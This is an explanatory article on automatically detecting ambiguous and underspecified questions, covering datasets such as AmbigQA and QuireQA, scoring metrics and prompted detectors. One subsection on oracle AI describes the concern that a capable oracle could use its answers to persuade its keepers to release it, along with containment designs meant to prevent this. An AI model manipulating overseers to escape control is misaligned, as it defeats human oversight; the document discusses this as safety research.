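# Automatic detection of ambiguous and underspecified questions in question answering

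## What makes a question ambiguous, and why one might filter an oracle's questions

Question answering is the branch of computing that builds programs to answer questions in ordinary language. The questions come from search engines, quiz collections and, increasingly, conversations with large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Researchers usually test question-answering programs on a list of questions with one stored answer each, assuming that every question has exactly one answer.

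"When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone come out?" seems ambiguous. The film had its world premiere in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in British and American cinemas on 16 November, so either date is right. The question could also refer to the novel, whose American edition appeared in 1998. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took a version of this question that includes the word "movie" from real Google searches, and they judged more than half of the searches in their sample to be ambiguous.

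A reading is one specific meaning that a question can have, and it determines what would count as the answer. A question is ambiguous when it has two or more readings whose answers differ. Someone who asks in which year the film came out may mean the premiere or the cinema release, but the answer is 2001 either way, so this difference does not make the question ambiguous. Because ambiguity depends on the answers, the wording alone cannot always settle whether a question is ambiguous. Min and colleagues treat ambiguity as depending on both the question and the evidence. A reader cannot tell from the Harry Potter question that there are two dates, and discovers them only by reading about the film.

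A well-posed question has one reading, rests on no false premise, and comes with a stated way to tell which answer is right. Many unambiguous questions fail one of the last two requirements.

### Underspecified questions

An underspecified question omits something its answer depends on, such as a time, place, entity or standard. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of questions on which a language model should abstain, describes a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A 10 kg dog needs 50 mg, and a 30 kg dog needs 150 mg.

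Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, sort the gaps in underspecified questions into four kinds. A necessary part can be missing, as when someone asks a voice assistant "what's the capital?" without naming a country. A name can refer to several things, as "the Giants" can mean a football team or a baseball team. The perspective can be unspecified, as in asking when the First World War broke out, which has different political and military answers. The standard of judgment can also be missing, as in a request for the best smartwatches of 2023. The question in their title doesn't specify the championship, the measure of wealth or the date. It comes from a widely used test collection whose stored answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered Leicester City and was marked wrong, although English football's second division is called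 the Championship and Leicester has played in it.

Even people who write about ambiguity overlook gaps of this kind. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a good reply to "Who has the highest goals in world football?" that names Ali Daei for the men's game and Christine Sinclair for the women's. Cristiano Ronaldo had passed Daei in 2021, so the reply distinguishes men's from women's football but overlooks that the answer changes over time.

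Researchers also use different terms for what makes a question ambiguous. Tanjim and colleagues give the example "Real name of gwen stacy in amazing spiderman?", a search that one study classifies as missing details and another as a clash between literal and intended meaning.

### What ambiguity is not

Philosophers distinguish vagueness from ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts "bat", which has two meanings, with "bald", which has one meaning but no sharp boundary. "Is my uncle bald?" has a single reading, but it has no firm answer if the uncle is a borderline case. Some philosophers treat a vague word as having many precise meanings at once, which brings vagueness close to ambiguity, though the entry describes the resemblance as weak. A question about categories can look vague but be ambiguous. "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?"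 is in the hand-checked set of ambiguous questions in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), because botanists and cooks each have a firm answer and their answers differ.

Linguists use the word "ambiguous" more narrowly than question-answering researchers do. The encyclopedia's example is a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says she is going to visit her sister. Linguists call this sentence general rather than ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which sister but none of its words or phrases has two meanings. The question "Where does your sister live?" has three answers for the same speaker, so anyone building a question-answering program has to treat it as ambiguous. People rarely notice such gaps because the setting fills them. For example, a customer who orders filet mignon expects it cooked in a restaurant and raw at a butcher's. A program that receives only the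 text of a question usually lacks this context.

A question can have many correct answers without being ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta is the capital of the US state. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true together. "How should I organize my desk?" is also unambiguous by this rule, because its many possible answers do not conflict. It is still not well-posed, because nothing in it determines which suggestion is right. The difference between being unambiguous and being well-posed matters to anyone who has to mark the answer.

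A false premise is an untrue assumption in a question. "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" has one reading but no answer, because he won only one Nobel. False premises are harder to recognise outside invented examples. One quiz question in the data of Huang and colleagues asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". Those names belong to two different pieces, one by Mendelssohn and one by Wagner, so the false premise is that they name the same piece. Their classifier, a language model prompted to find underspecified questions, flagged the question as having several possible references.

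Last, the answer may be unknown. "What did Julius Caesar eat on his tenth birthday?" is a clear question, but no record of the answer survives. Kirichenko and colleagues offer a usable test: a question with an unknown answer stays unanswerable whatever details the asker adds, whereas the dosage question becomes easy once the owner gives the dog's weight. Detectors can make mistakes here too. The classifier of Huang and colleagues also flagged a question about the vaccine for the disease that killed a composer's father, on the ground that the cause of death is disputed. Rewording the question would not settle that dispute.

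### How to score a detector

A detector is a program that labels a question ambiguous or clear, or gives it an ambiguity score. Lee and colleagues describe the consequences of the two errors it can make. If it misses an ambiguous question, the system answers under one reading, which may be wrong. If it flags a clear question, the user must deal with a pointless request for clarification. Studies report several numbers because no single one captures both errors.

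Suppose people have labelled 100 questions, 20 as ambiguous and 80 as clear, and a detector sorts them into three bands by score.

| Detector's score | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 2 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 |
| Low | 4 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

The base rate, the share of incoming questions that are ambiguous, is 20%. If the detector flags every question in the high and middle bands, it catches 16 of the 20 ambiguous questions, a recall of 80%. It does not flag 72 of the 80 clear questions, a specificity of 90%. Of the 24 questions it flags, 16 are ambiguous, a precision of 67%.

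F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. For the ambiguous class it is 0.73. For the clear class, the detector passes 76 questions, 72 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 95%, a recall of 90%, and an F1 of 0.92. Reporting both F1 scores matters because a program that never flagged anything would label 80 of the 100 questions correctly and reach an F1 of 0.89 on the clear class, but zero on the ambiguous class.

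All these figures depend on where the designer sets the threshold. If the detector flags only the high band, precision rises to 83% and specificity to 97.5%, while recall falls to 50%. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random ambiguous question above a random clear one. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The ambiguous question is in the higher band in 1,212 of them, and the two share a band in 344, which by convention count half. The AUROC is therefore (1,212 + 344/2) / 1,600 = 0.865, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A high AUROC means the ranking is good overall, but it does not measure how many ambiguous questions the detector misses at a particular threshold.

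Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on the base rate of ambiguous questions. On 50 ambiguous and 50 clear questions, the same detector flags 40 of the ambiguous ones and 5 of the clear ones, so its precision rises from 67% to 89%. Recall and specificity stay the same as long as the questions are of the same kind. Precision and F1 scores from evenly balanced test sets are therefore a poor guide to performance in practice, where nobody knows the base rate well.

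Huang and colleagues ran their classifier on four standard test collections. It flagged as underspecified between 16% of questions (in TriviaQA, a quiz collection) and 53% (in FRAMES, whose questions chain several facts together). These rates are uncertain because the classifier labelled only 71% of questions correctly on a trial set of 855, about half of them underspecified. If it wrongly flags even one clear question in ten, it would flag 10% of a collection with no underspecified questions, so a good part of the 16% may be false alarms.

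Which error matters more depends on the use. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because the models they tested were generally right when they declined to give a definite answer. Specificity would matter more for a company chatbot that annoyed customers with unnecessary clarifying questions.

### Oracle AI and the questions it receives

An oracle AI is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), studied the idea as one response to the prospect of systems far more intelligent than people, whose possibly flawed goals could shape the future. They found that even this narrow approach presents considerable difficulties. Armstrong and O'Rourke, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), focus on the danger that a capable oracle could use its answers to persuade its keepers to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose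 from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. With their counterfactual oracle, there is some small probability that the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic scorer rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a related proposal, the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues (2025), which has no goals of its own and pairs a model of the world with a machine for answering questions about it.

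The main reason to filter questions comes from the counterfactual design. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict it to matters that "can be carefully and fully specified", because the answer is scored without a person to interpret it. One of their scoring rules gives a reward of −(F − o)², where F is the true value and o the oracle's answer, so the average reward is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Suppose someone had asked such an oracle in the summer of 2001 on which day of November the Harry Potter film would come out, and the oracle foresaw both the premiere on the 4th and the cinema release on the 16th but gave the scorer even odds of using either. Answering 4 or 16 would give an average reward of −72, and answering 10 would give −36. The highest-scoring answer is therefore 10 November, which is neither the premiere nor the cinema release. If the asker had had to choose one reading,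 the reward would have favoured the date they wanted. The reason for filtering is weaker for the low-bandwidth oracle, where Armstrong and O'Rourke allow that a sufficiently intelligent system might infer what its users want without a full specification. Under either design, a clear question may still be a bad one to ask. In their simulation of 26 companies, the question of a firm's profit is unambiguous, but a firm that would have made a profit of 6 makes 7.8 once the oracle publicly predicts 6.

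A designer who wants to admit only well-posed questions needs a way to recognise them. Careful reading by a person is not enough, as the Harry Potter question shows. Min and colleagues' annotators usually had to run several searches and open several Wikipedia pages to find the different answers. The designer could instead place a detector before the oracle to admit or reject each question. Even a perfect ambiguity detector would check only that a question has a single reading, so false premises and missing standards of judgement would need separate checks. Could existing detectors enforce the designer's rule, and how many good questions would they reject?

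## How questions are labelled ambiguous

The scoring example in the previous section depended on correct labels for all 100 questions. People find this labelling hard, and research groups disagree about what the label should mean. Three of the datasets discussed below take their questions from AmbigQA, so its method affects them too.

### Building AmbigQA

Min and colleagues started from NQ-Open, which pairs questions people typed into Google with short answers from Wikipedia. Five annotators had answered each question in its test set, and on average two of them gave the same answer 49.2% of the time. Some of the disagreement is only in wording, because the comparison matches answers as strings, but Min and colleagues attribute much of it to ambiguity. They therefore designed a task that allows several answers.

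In this task a program receives a question and returns a list of pairs, each with one answer and one disambiguated question. The disambiguated question is a rewrite that keeps only the reading that the answer fits, and it should change the original as little as possible. For a question about the season in which Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*, the list has two pairs, because the characters marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. If a question has only one reading, the list has one pair and the question needs no rewriting. A question counts as ambiguous if the annotators end up with more than one pair, so Min and colleagues did not have to write complex guidelines on what ambiguity is.

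Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled the questions in February and March 2020. In the first stage, workers called generators saw a question and a search box restricted to English Wikipedia. They copied out every plausible answer they found and rewrote the question to fit each one, earning 75 cents a question. Generators could skip a question if Wikipedia had no answer or if the question was ill-formed, too subjective or too ambiguous, such as "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?" Some of the vaguest searches therefore probably never entered the dataset.

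Two generators worked separately on each question in the development set, which is used to adjust programs, and the test set, which is used for the final score. A third worker, the validator, then reviewed both lists and could accept a list, reject it, or combine the valid pairs from both into a new one. Min and colleagues skipped validation when the two lists matched exactly, which happened for 37% of questions. For the training set, from which programs learn, they used one generator and no validator.

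Questions about the present, such as "When does the new Family Guy season come out?", can have a different answer every year, and a full list would be very long. Min and colleagues therefore told workers to replace such a question with rewrites about, at most, the three most recent events before 1 January 2018. The Family Guy question has three readings in the dataset, for seasons 16, 15 and 14, though someone who typed it into Google presumably meant only one of them.

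The finished dataset has 14,042 questions. The share with more than one question-answer pair is 47% for the 10,036 training questions, 51% for the 2,002 development questions and 56% for the 2,004 test questions. Min and colleagues sorted 100 items from the development set into six types of ambiguity, and an item can belong to several types.

| Type | Share | Example | Readings and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
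| Event references | 39% | In which season do Meredith and Derek marry? | Informally: 5. Legally: 7 |
| Properties | 27% | How many episodes does season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins* have? | Without the direct-to-video episode: 25. With it: 26 |
| Entity references | 23% | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career? | Clay Matthews Jr.: 69.5. Clay Matthews III: 91.5 |
| Answer types | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | Group: Hillsong Live. Lead singer: Brooke Ligertwood |
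| Time-dependency | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | Season 16: 1 October 2017. Season 15: 25 September 2016. Season 14: 27 September 2015 |
| Multiple sub-questions | 3% | Who was British PM and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Prime minister: Winston Churchill. Viceroy: Victor Hope |

### Answer F1 and edit F1

Min and colleagues score a program's list of question-answer pairs with two measures. One of their examples is "Where was Snow White and the Huntsman filmed?" The annotators' list has three pairs: the beach scenes at Marloes Sands Beach, the principal photography in the United Kingdom, and the castle at Gateholm island. One program gave the same locations for the beach scenes and the principal photography but left out the castle.

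Answer F1 does not depend on the rewrites. Both of the program's answers are on the annotators' list, so its precision is 2/2. It found two of the three answers, so its recall is 2/3, and the answer F1 is 0.80.

Edit F1 also scores the rewritten questions. Each correct answer earns a score between 0 and 1, instead of a full point, for how well the program edited the question. This score is the F1 between the program's edits and the annotators' edits, where each edit is a word added to or deleted from the original question. For the beach scenes, the annotators added "were", "beach", "scenes", "for" and "predominantly", and deleted "was" and "the". The program made the same edits except that it wrote "mostly" instead of "predominantly", so six of its seven edits match, which gives 6/7 or 0.86. For the principal photography, the annotators made four edits and the program made three of them and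 no others, which also gives 0.86. The two scores add up to 1.71, so precision is 1.71/2 = 0.86, recall is 1.71/3 = 0.57, and the edit F1 is 0.69.

The example shows a weakness of edit F1, since "mostly" and "predominantly" mean the same thing here. Answer F1 has a more serious weakness, because it can give credit for an answer to a wrongly rewritten question. Another program, which rewrote the question without reading Wikipedia, gave Marloes Sands Beach as the answer to where the film was shot in 2017, although the film came out in 2012. Its answer F1 is still 0.40, because the beach is on the annotators' list, but its edit F1 is 0. Min and colleagues also counted edits because a minimal rewrite shares most of its words with the original, so a program that copies the original question does well on ordinary measures of text similarity but scores 0 on edit F1.

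### How far the annotators agreed

Answer F1 can also measure agreement between two workers. Min and colleagues scored the generators' lists against each other on the development set, and the average was 60.8 out of 100. That is slightly lower than the 67 two workers would score if one found two answers and the other found only one of them. The 37% of questions with identical lists score 100 each, so the rest average about 38. Some of the disagreement on those questions may again come from wording.

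Agreement was much higher at the validation stage. Two of the researchers went through 50 validated questions, and their answers matched the workers' with an average F1 of 89.0. Min and colleagues conclude that people mostly agree on where the boundary between valid and invalid answers lies. This is reasonable, although the sample was small and the workers had received quick, detailed feedback from the same researchers. The agreement figures for the two stages also measure different skills. People can usually tell whether an answer they are shown is acceptable, but two people searching separately often don't find the same answers.

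Comparing the training and development sets gives some idea of how many readings a single worker misses. NQ-Open's training and development questions come from the same source, so the two sets should contain about the same share of ambiguous questions. Workers marked 47% of training questions as ambiguous, with one worker per question, and 51% of development questions, with two generators and a validator per question. Min and colleagues suggest that the single worker's lower recall is the likely reason for the gap.

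The share is higher still in the test set, at 56%, for a different reason. NQ-Open includes only questions for which at least one annotator found a short answer. The training and development questions had one annotator each, and the test questions had five. A question for which each annotator has a 50% chance of finding a short answer therefore has a 50% chance of entering the development set and a 97% chance of entering the test set. As a result, the test set has more hard questions, and apparently more ambiguous ones. The base rate varies by nine percentage points within this one dataset because of how researchers collected and annotated the questions.

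Some of the questions that AmbigQA labels clear have a second reading. Min and colleagues found that AmbigQA's answers omit NQ-Open's stored answer for 29.4% of the development questions. They examined 50 of these cases and found AmbigQA right in 92%. Most commonly, the two datasets only worded the answer differently, and in 22% the stored answer was wrong. But for "In which year were chips used inside the computer for the first time?" AmbigQA gives only 1962, the year of the first prototype. The first production computer with chips came in 1974, so the question should have had two question-answer pairs.

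### Long answers, context and conversation

Later datasets extended AmbigQA's approach to other situations. In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) observe that a bare list of answers may not help someone who doesn't know why there are several. For example, France had two rulers in 1830 because a revolution replaced one with the other, but AmbigQA's question-answer pairs leave out the revolution. Stelmakh and colleagues hired 27 trained annotators to write paragraph-length answers that explain where the ambiguity comes from and how the short answers are related.

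Stelmakh and colleagues' selection of questions also serves as a check on AmbigQA. At least one AmbigQA annotator had found 7,207 of the 14,042 questions ambiguous. Stelmakh and colleagues removed 417 of these because they had more than six readings (one had 46), too many to fit into a coherent paragraph. They then removed another 474, or 7% of the remainder, because their own annotators had doubts about the readings, which left 6,316. The researchers warn that some of these doubts could be the annotators' own misunderstandings. The annotators may also have let other errors pass, since they were writing answers and not auditing the labels.

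In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) study questions whose answers depend on when or where they are asked, and estimate that these make up about 16.5% of NQ-Open. Min and colleagues rewrote such questions, but Zhang and Choi keep the wording and supply the date or place separately, and the program has to give the answer that fits. Such a question is ambiguous only to a program that doesn't know the context, but supplying the context doesn't make it easy. Programs trained on older data lost about 15 points of accuracy on questions asked in the present, even when they could consult an updated collection of documents.

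In a conversation, the missing context is usually what the speakers have just said. *Abg-CoQA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes its questions from conversations about text passages. In one, the speakers have been discussing Meryl Streep's role in *Out of Africa*, and the next question is "What did she do?" "She" could mean the character, who tries to run a coffee plantation, or the actress.

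Few conversational questions are ambiguous when the whole conversation is available, so Guo and colleagues showed annotators only the last one or two exchanges. They also favoured questions that a program answered correctly with the full conversation but wrongly with the shortened one. Even so, annotators labelled only 994 of the 8,615 questions (11.5%) ambiguous. Many of the 994 were probably clear to the people in the original conversation. In a pilot on 50 questions from another conversational dataset, the rate was 2%.

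Two workers labelled the same 68 questions with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Guo and colleagues call this fair agreement and describe the task as subjective. Their best program reached an F1 of 23.6% on the ambiguous class, but because the labels are so unreliable, it is hard to tell how much of that poor result is due to the program.

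### Different answers or conflicting answers

AmbigQA treats a question as ambiguous if it has different answers. Lee and colleagues think this is too broad and require that the answers also conflict, as in the previous section's example about the capital of Georgia. Their main example against AmbigQA is "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" AmbigQA labels it ambiguous because its answers include a peak, a state and a country. Lee and colleagues label it unambiguous because these all describe the same tree's location.

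Their annotators assigned two answers to the same interpretation if a single response could include both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. The guidelines name three situations where this is possible. The answers can be items on one list, like the filming locations of the second *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. They can give the same location more or less precisely, as with answers about where the bristlecone pine is found. Or they can describe different aspects of the same thing, as when someone asks who sings "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" and the answers are the band and its vocalist.

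These guidelines correct mistakes, but they also reject some of what Min and colleagues meant to include. The question about "What a Beautiful Name", which illustrates the "answer types" category in AmbigQA, also has a group and its lead singer as answers. The *Snow White* question asks for filming locations, so by the same reasoning it would have one reading instead of three. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024), a survey of question-answering datasets, calls "Where is the telephone area code 571 located?" a prime example of an ambiguous question, since the asker could want counties, cities or a general area. Lee and colleagues would presumably count these as one location described at different levels of detail.

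The test is hard to apply to some questions. Charles X and Louis-Philippe both ruled France during 1830, so a reply could list both, and the question would then be unambiguous. But the question asks for "the ruler", and someone who wants to know who was in power in December would find the mention of Charles X misleading. The label therefore depends on what the asker wants, which the annotator has to guess.

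Which definition is better depends on how the answer is used. A chatbot can answer the bristlecone question with the peak, the state and the country, without asking the user a clarifying question. Lee and colleagues have this use in mind. An automatic scorer that stores only the name of the peak would mark "the United States" wrong, so the question is badly posed for scoring even though it has a single reading.

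### The QuireQA benchmark

Lee and colleagues sort questions into four classes. *Surface-detectable ambiguous* questions are visibly broken or incomplete, such as "what is the" or "who sings this". *Knowledge-dependent ambiguous* questions are well formed, but a reader needs to know some facts to see the ambiguity. For example, a question about when *The Simpsons* first appeared on television could refer to its 1987 debut as a short cartoon or its 1989 debut as a series of its own. *Closed unambiguous* questions have one answer or a limited set of compatible answers. *Open unambiguous* questions, such as how to sleep well at night, have an unlimited number of compatible answers.

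Lee and colleagues built their benchmark, QuireQA, by labelling 4,703 questions from four sources. One is ORCAS, a collection of real web searches. Another is AmbER, which groups Wikipedia entries that share a name, such as those for the musician and the basketball player both called Billy Preston. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions about these entries. A third source, Dolly-15K, consists of instructions written by people.

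| Source | Surface-detectable ambiguous | Knowledge-dependent ambiguous | Closed unambiguous | Open unambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAS | 1,512 | 2 | 60 | 37 | 1,611 |
| AmbigQA | 0 | 414 | 1,254 | 11 | 1,679 |
| AmbER | 0 | 317 | 83 | 0 | 400 |
| Dolly-15K | 0 | 4 | 61 | 948 | 1,013 |
| Total | 1,512 | 737 | 1,458 | 996 | 4,703 |

Two thirds of the ambiguous questions in QuireQA are fragments or nonsense from web searches, which a program can recognise without knowing any facts. A high score on the ambiguous class may therefore be a poor measure of how well a program handles the 737 questions with conflicting interpretations. The classes also correspond closely to the sources. All the fragments come from ORCAS and 95% of the open questions come from Dolly-15K, so a program could do well on these two classes by learning to recognise each source.

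The AmbigQA portion allows a direct comparison between the two definitions. Lee and colleagues sampled 2,000 AmbigQA questions and removed 321 because their answers change over time. Of the remaining 1,679, AmbigQA had labelled 605 ambiguous and 1,074 unambiguous. Lee and colleagues changed 206 of the ambiguous labels (34%) to unambiguous and 15 of the unambiguous labels (1.4%) to ambiguous, which left 414 ambiguous questions.

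Lee and colleagues did all this labelling themselves. Two of them separately labelled 150 questions and agreed on 88%, with a kappa of 0.81, far better agreement than among the workers in Abg-CoQA. But both belonged to the team that wrote the definition, and 50 of the 150 questions were fragments. If they agreed on all the fragments, they agreed on 82% of the well-formed questions.

### Errors in AmbigQA

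A change of definition does not explain every problem with the labels. *What Is a Clarification?* introduces AmbigQA-HQ, a smaller set built by checking AmbigQA by hand to get complete and reliable lists of readings. It has 100 ambiguous questions, 96 from AmbigQA and four new ones.

Some AmbigQA questions failed the check because their extra readings came from changes to the question. "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" has two question-answer pairs in AmbigQA, but they are the two halves of one request. A question about the first quad jump in figure skating had been rewritten to ask about the first woman to land one, which is a different question. "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", which has separate readings for 2017, 2016 and June 2014 in AmbigQA, failed for the same reason.

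Even the questions that really were ambiguous often needed corrections. For "When did 'The Haves and the Have Nots' start?", the team kept the readings about the television series and the stage play and removed one about episodes 105 to 107. AmbigQA had six rewrites of a question about who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart", four with the answer Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced it, and two with the answer Bonnie Tyler, who first recorded it. The team reduced them to two. It split a reading about the women in ZZ Top's "Legs" video into three because three different women fitted it. AmbigQA also dated the filming of the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* to July 1974, which the team corrected to July to August 1973.

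The researchers give no error rate, and one could not be estimated from hand-picked questions, but there is indirect evidence that the errors affect scores. They asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to list every plausible answer to each question, then compared its list with the reference answers it could produce when given the matching rewrite. The average F1 was 46.9 on 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and 68.5 on AmbigQA-HQ. *What Is a Clarification?* attributes gaps of this kind mainly to annotation errors. Selection could also explain some of the difference, since a person choosing genuinely ambiguous questions may prefer those whose readings are easy to state.

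Labels can differ widely for questions whose answers change over time. A detector that labels the iPhone question clear is wrong under AmbigQA but correct under AmbigQA-HQ. QuireQA excludes most such questions but keeps 28 whose answers should stay the same for some time, such as which country is the most populous. Zhang and Choi would supply the date with the question and expect a single answer.

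### What this means for a detector's score

The relabelling by Lee and colleagues can be used to estimate how much the choice of definition alone can lower a detector's score. A detector that applied their definition perfectly to the 1,679 AmbigQA questions would flag 414 as ambiguous. Of these, 399 are labelled ambiguous in AmbigQA, and the detector would miss another 206 that are. Measured against AmbigQA's original labels, it would have 96% precision but only 66% recall, with an F1 of 0.78 on the ambiguous class and 0.91 on the clear class. A detector that reproduced AmbigQA's labels perfectly would get the same F1 scores against the labels of Lee and colleagues, with precision and recall swapped. These figures leave out the 321 questions whose answers change over time, so the real gap between the definitions is probably wider.

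A program trained on AmbigQA's labels can score above an F1 of 0.78 by learning the annotators' habits, including the bad ones. Comparing programs on the same labels can still be informative, because the errors are the same for every program. But scores from AmbigQA and QuireQA are not comparable, and a difference of a few points between two studies may be due to the labels.

Label errors also affect recall and specificity differently. In the sample they checked, Lee and colleagues agreed with a far larger share of the clear labels than of the ambiguous ones. When a detector flags a question that AmbigQA labels clear, the flag is probably a false alarm, though the detector may sometimes have found a reading that the annotators overlooked, as with the computer chips. When it classifies a question as clear but AmbigQA labels it ambiguous, there is roughly a one in three chance that Lee and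 colleagues would agree with the detector. Recall measured on AmbigQA is therefore likely to be too low by their definition.

Someone filtering questions for the counterfactual oracle described in the previous section can't simply adopt the more lenient definition to get a better score, because the oracle's automatic scorer has trouble with the bristlecone question whether or not it is labelled ambiguous. AmbigQA's broad label is closer to what the designer needs, although its treatment of two-part and time-dependent questions would need correcting. The designer would do better to label a sample of the questions the oracle will actually receive, with at least two people searching separately for each one, and to measure the detector on that sample.

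## Detectors that judge the question itself

Some detectors judge whether a question is ambiguous or underspecified before anyone has tried to answer it. Some ask a language model for its judgement, some use a classifier trained on labelled questions, and others predict ambiguity from a model's internal activations. These detectors take little compute because they look nothing up, but for the same reason they can miss ambiguity that isn't visible in the wording. The wording of the Harry Potter question doesn't show that there are two release dates, so such a detector can catch the ambiguity only if its underlying model learned about both dates in training.

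### Asking a language model for a verdict

A prompted detector needs no training of its own. The designer gives a language model an instruction and the question, and the model returns text containing a verdict. Huang and colleagues' prompt tells the model to act as an expert analyst, write out its reasoning, and then decide whether a query is "fully specified" or "underspecified". The prompt defines neither term, so the model relies on whatever meanings it learned in training. The output is a label rather than a score, but a designer who wants an adjustable threshold can run the prompt several times on the same question and count the verdicts.

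The early evidence on this method comes from *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, just under half of them ambiguous. It sorts the ambiguous questions into eight categories in three groups: questions that conflict with the model's knowledge, questions whose wording has several meanings, and clearly worded questions that lack a detail needed for a good answer.

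| Group | Category | Example | Ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic misalignment | Unfamiliar | Find the price of Samsung Chromecast | 684 |
| Epistemic misalignment | Contradiction | A sorting task whose worked examples fit two different rules | 600 |
| Linguistic ambiguity | Lexical | Tell me about the source of Nile (the river or a board game) | 815 |
| Linguistic ambiguity | Semantic | When did he land on the moon? | 400 |
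| Aleatoric output | Whom | Suggest me some gifts for my mother | 762 |
| Aleatoric output | When | How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup? | 779 |
| Aleatoric output | Where | Tell me how to reach New York | 487 |
| Aleatoric output | What | Who played Thanos in *Guardians of the Galaxy*? | 1,255 |

The categories use the word "ambiguous" very broadly. Samsung doesn't make the Chromecast, so the first example is closer to a question with a false premise than to one with two readings. Under the conflict rule of Lee and colleagues, the request for gift ideas would probably count as clear, like the question about organising a desk. Zhang, Qin and colleagues drew part of the last four categories from AmbigQA, along with its older labels, and followed its broad rule. Five language experts checked the whole collection.

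Zhang, Qin and colleagues then tested ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 version) and four open models with 13 to 70 billion parameters on a sample of 3,600 questions. They tried each model with and without two worked examples in the prompt, and with and without an instruction to analyse the question before judging it. ChatGPT did best, with an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give about 50%. Its best result was 57%, with the analysis and no examples. It needed about a dozen examples to do better than it did with none.

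The smaller models scored near 50% because they called most questions ambiguous, not because they guessed. On the category with unclear pronouns, two of the Llama 2 models scored exactly what they would have by giving every question the same label. On contradictory instructions, ChatGPT was right only 38% of the time, and 82% of its errors were failures to detect the ambiguity. Zhang, Qin and colleagues suspect that its training pushed it to answer every request.

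The scores don't support their view that the four categories of missing detail are ChatGPT's strength. Each category had 200 ambiguous questions and 800 clear ones, so a program that called every question clear would be right 80% of the time. With two examples in the prompt, ChatGPT was right between 63% and 69% of the time.

The wording of the prompt can reverse a model's bias. Lee and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model, the factual questions in QuireQA without any supporting text. With a plain question-answering prompt, the model hardly ever flagged a question as ambiguous, and its F1 on the ambiguous class was 2.8%. With instructions that mentioned ambiguity, it flagged every question, and its F1 on the clear class was zero. With one of the CLAMBER prompts, the model must either answer or ask a clarifying question, and its choice counts as its judgement of whether the question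 is ambiguous. This measures willingness to ask as well as recognition, and *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models often recognise an ambiguity without asking about it.

### Estimating how many questions are underspecified

Huang and colleagues used a prompted detector to obtain the shares of underspecified questions they reported for four test collections. To choose a model for it, they assembled a trial set of 855 questions, 424 underspecified and 431 fully specified, from CLAMBER and two other collections. They left out AmbigQA because its crowd workers had applied inconsistent thresholds and had searched so thoroughly that they found gaps few readers would notice. They also prepared a second set of 150 questions, including some AmbigQA questions they had verified, and an author trained in formal linguistics reviewed every label in it.

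Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, was the best of ten open models. It labelled 71% of the 855 questions correctly and 77% of the set of 150. Qwen3-32B, which is eight times as large, scored 70% and 72%. Huang and colleagues call the difference notable, but it is only seven or eight questions on the smaller set and about one percentage point on the larger. They also chose the best model using the same questions on which they report its accuracy, which slightly inflates its scores.

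The classifier's written explanations are no more dependable than its labels. For the quiz question about "The Wedding March", it listed three possible references, including "Here Comes the Bride" from a 1935 film of *The Wizard of Oz*. The famous film came out in 1939, and the tune known as "Here Comes the Bride" is by Wagner.

False alarms could account for much of the 16% that this classifier flagged in TriviaQA. Some arithmetic shows whether that figure and the 53% for FRAMES can be corrected for its errors. If π is the true share of underspecified questions, r the recall and s the specificity, the classifier flags a share πr + (1 − π)(1 − s). Solving for π gives

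π = (share flagged − (1 − s)) / (r + s − 1).

On a set with equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy is the average of recall (r) and specificity (s), so an accuracy of 0.71 means that r + s is about 1.42 and the denominator, r + s − 1, is about 0.42. The individual values of r and s are unknown. If the false-alarm rate, 1 − s, were 15.9%, every flag in TriviaQA would be a false alarm, and the true share would be zero there and (0.534 − 0.159) / 0.42, or 89%, in FRAMES. If the rate were 11.4%, the shares would be 11% and 100%. Any rate outside this range would put the share for one of the two collections below 0% or above 100%.

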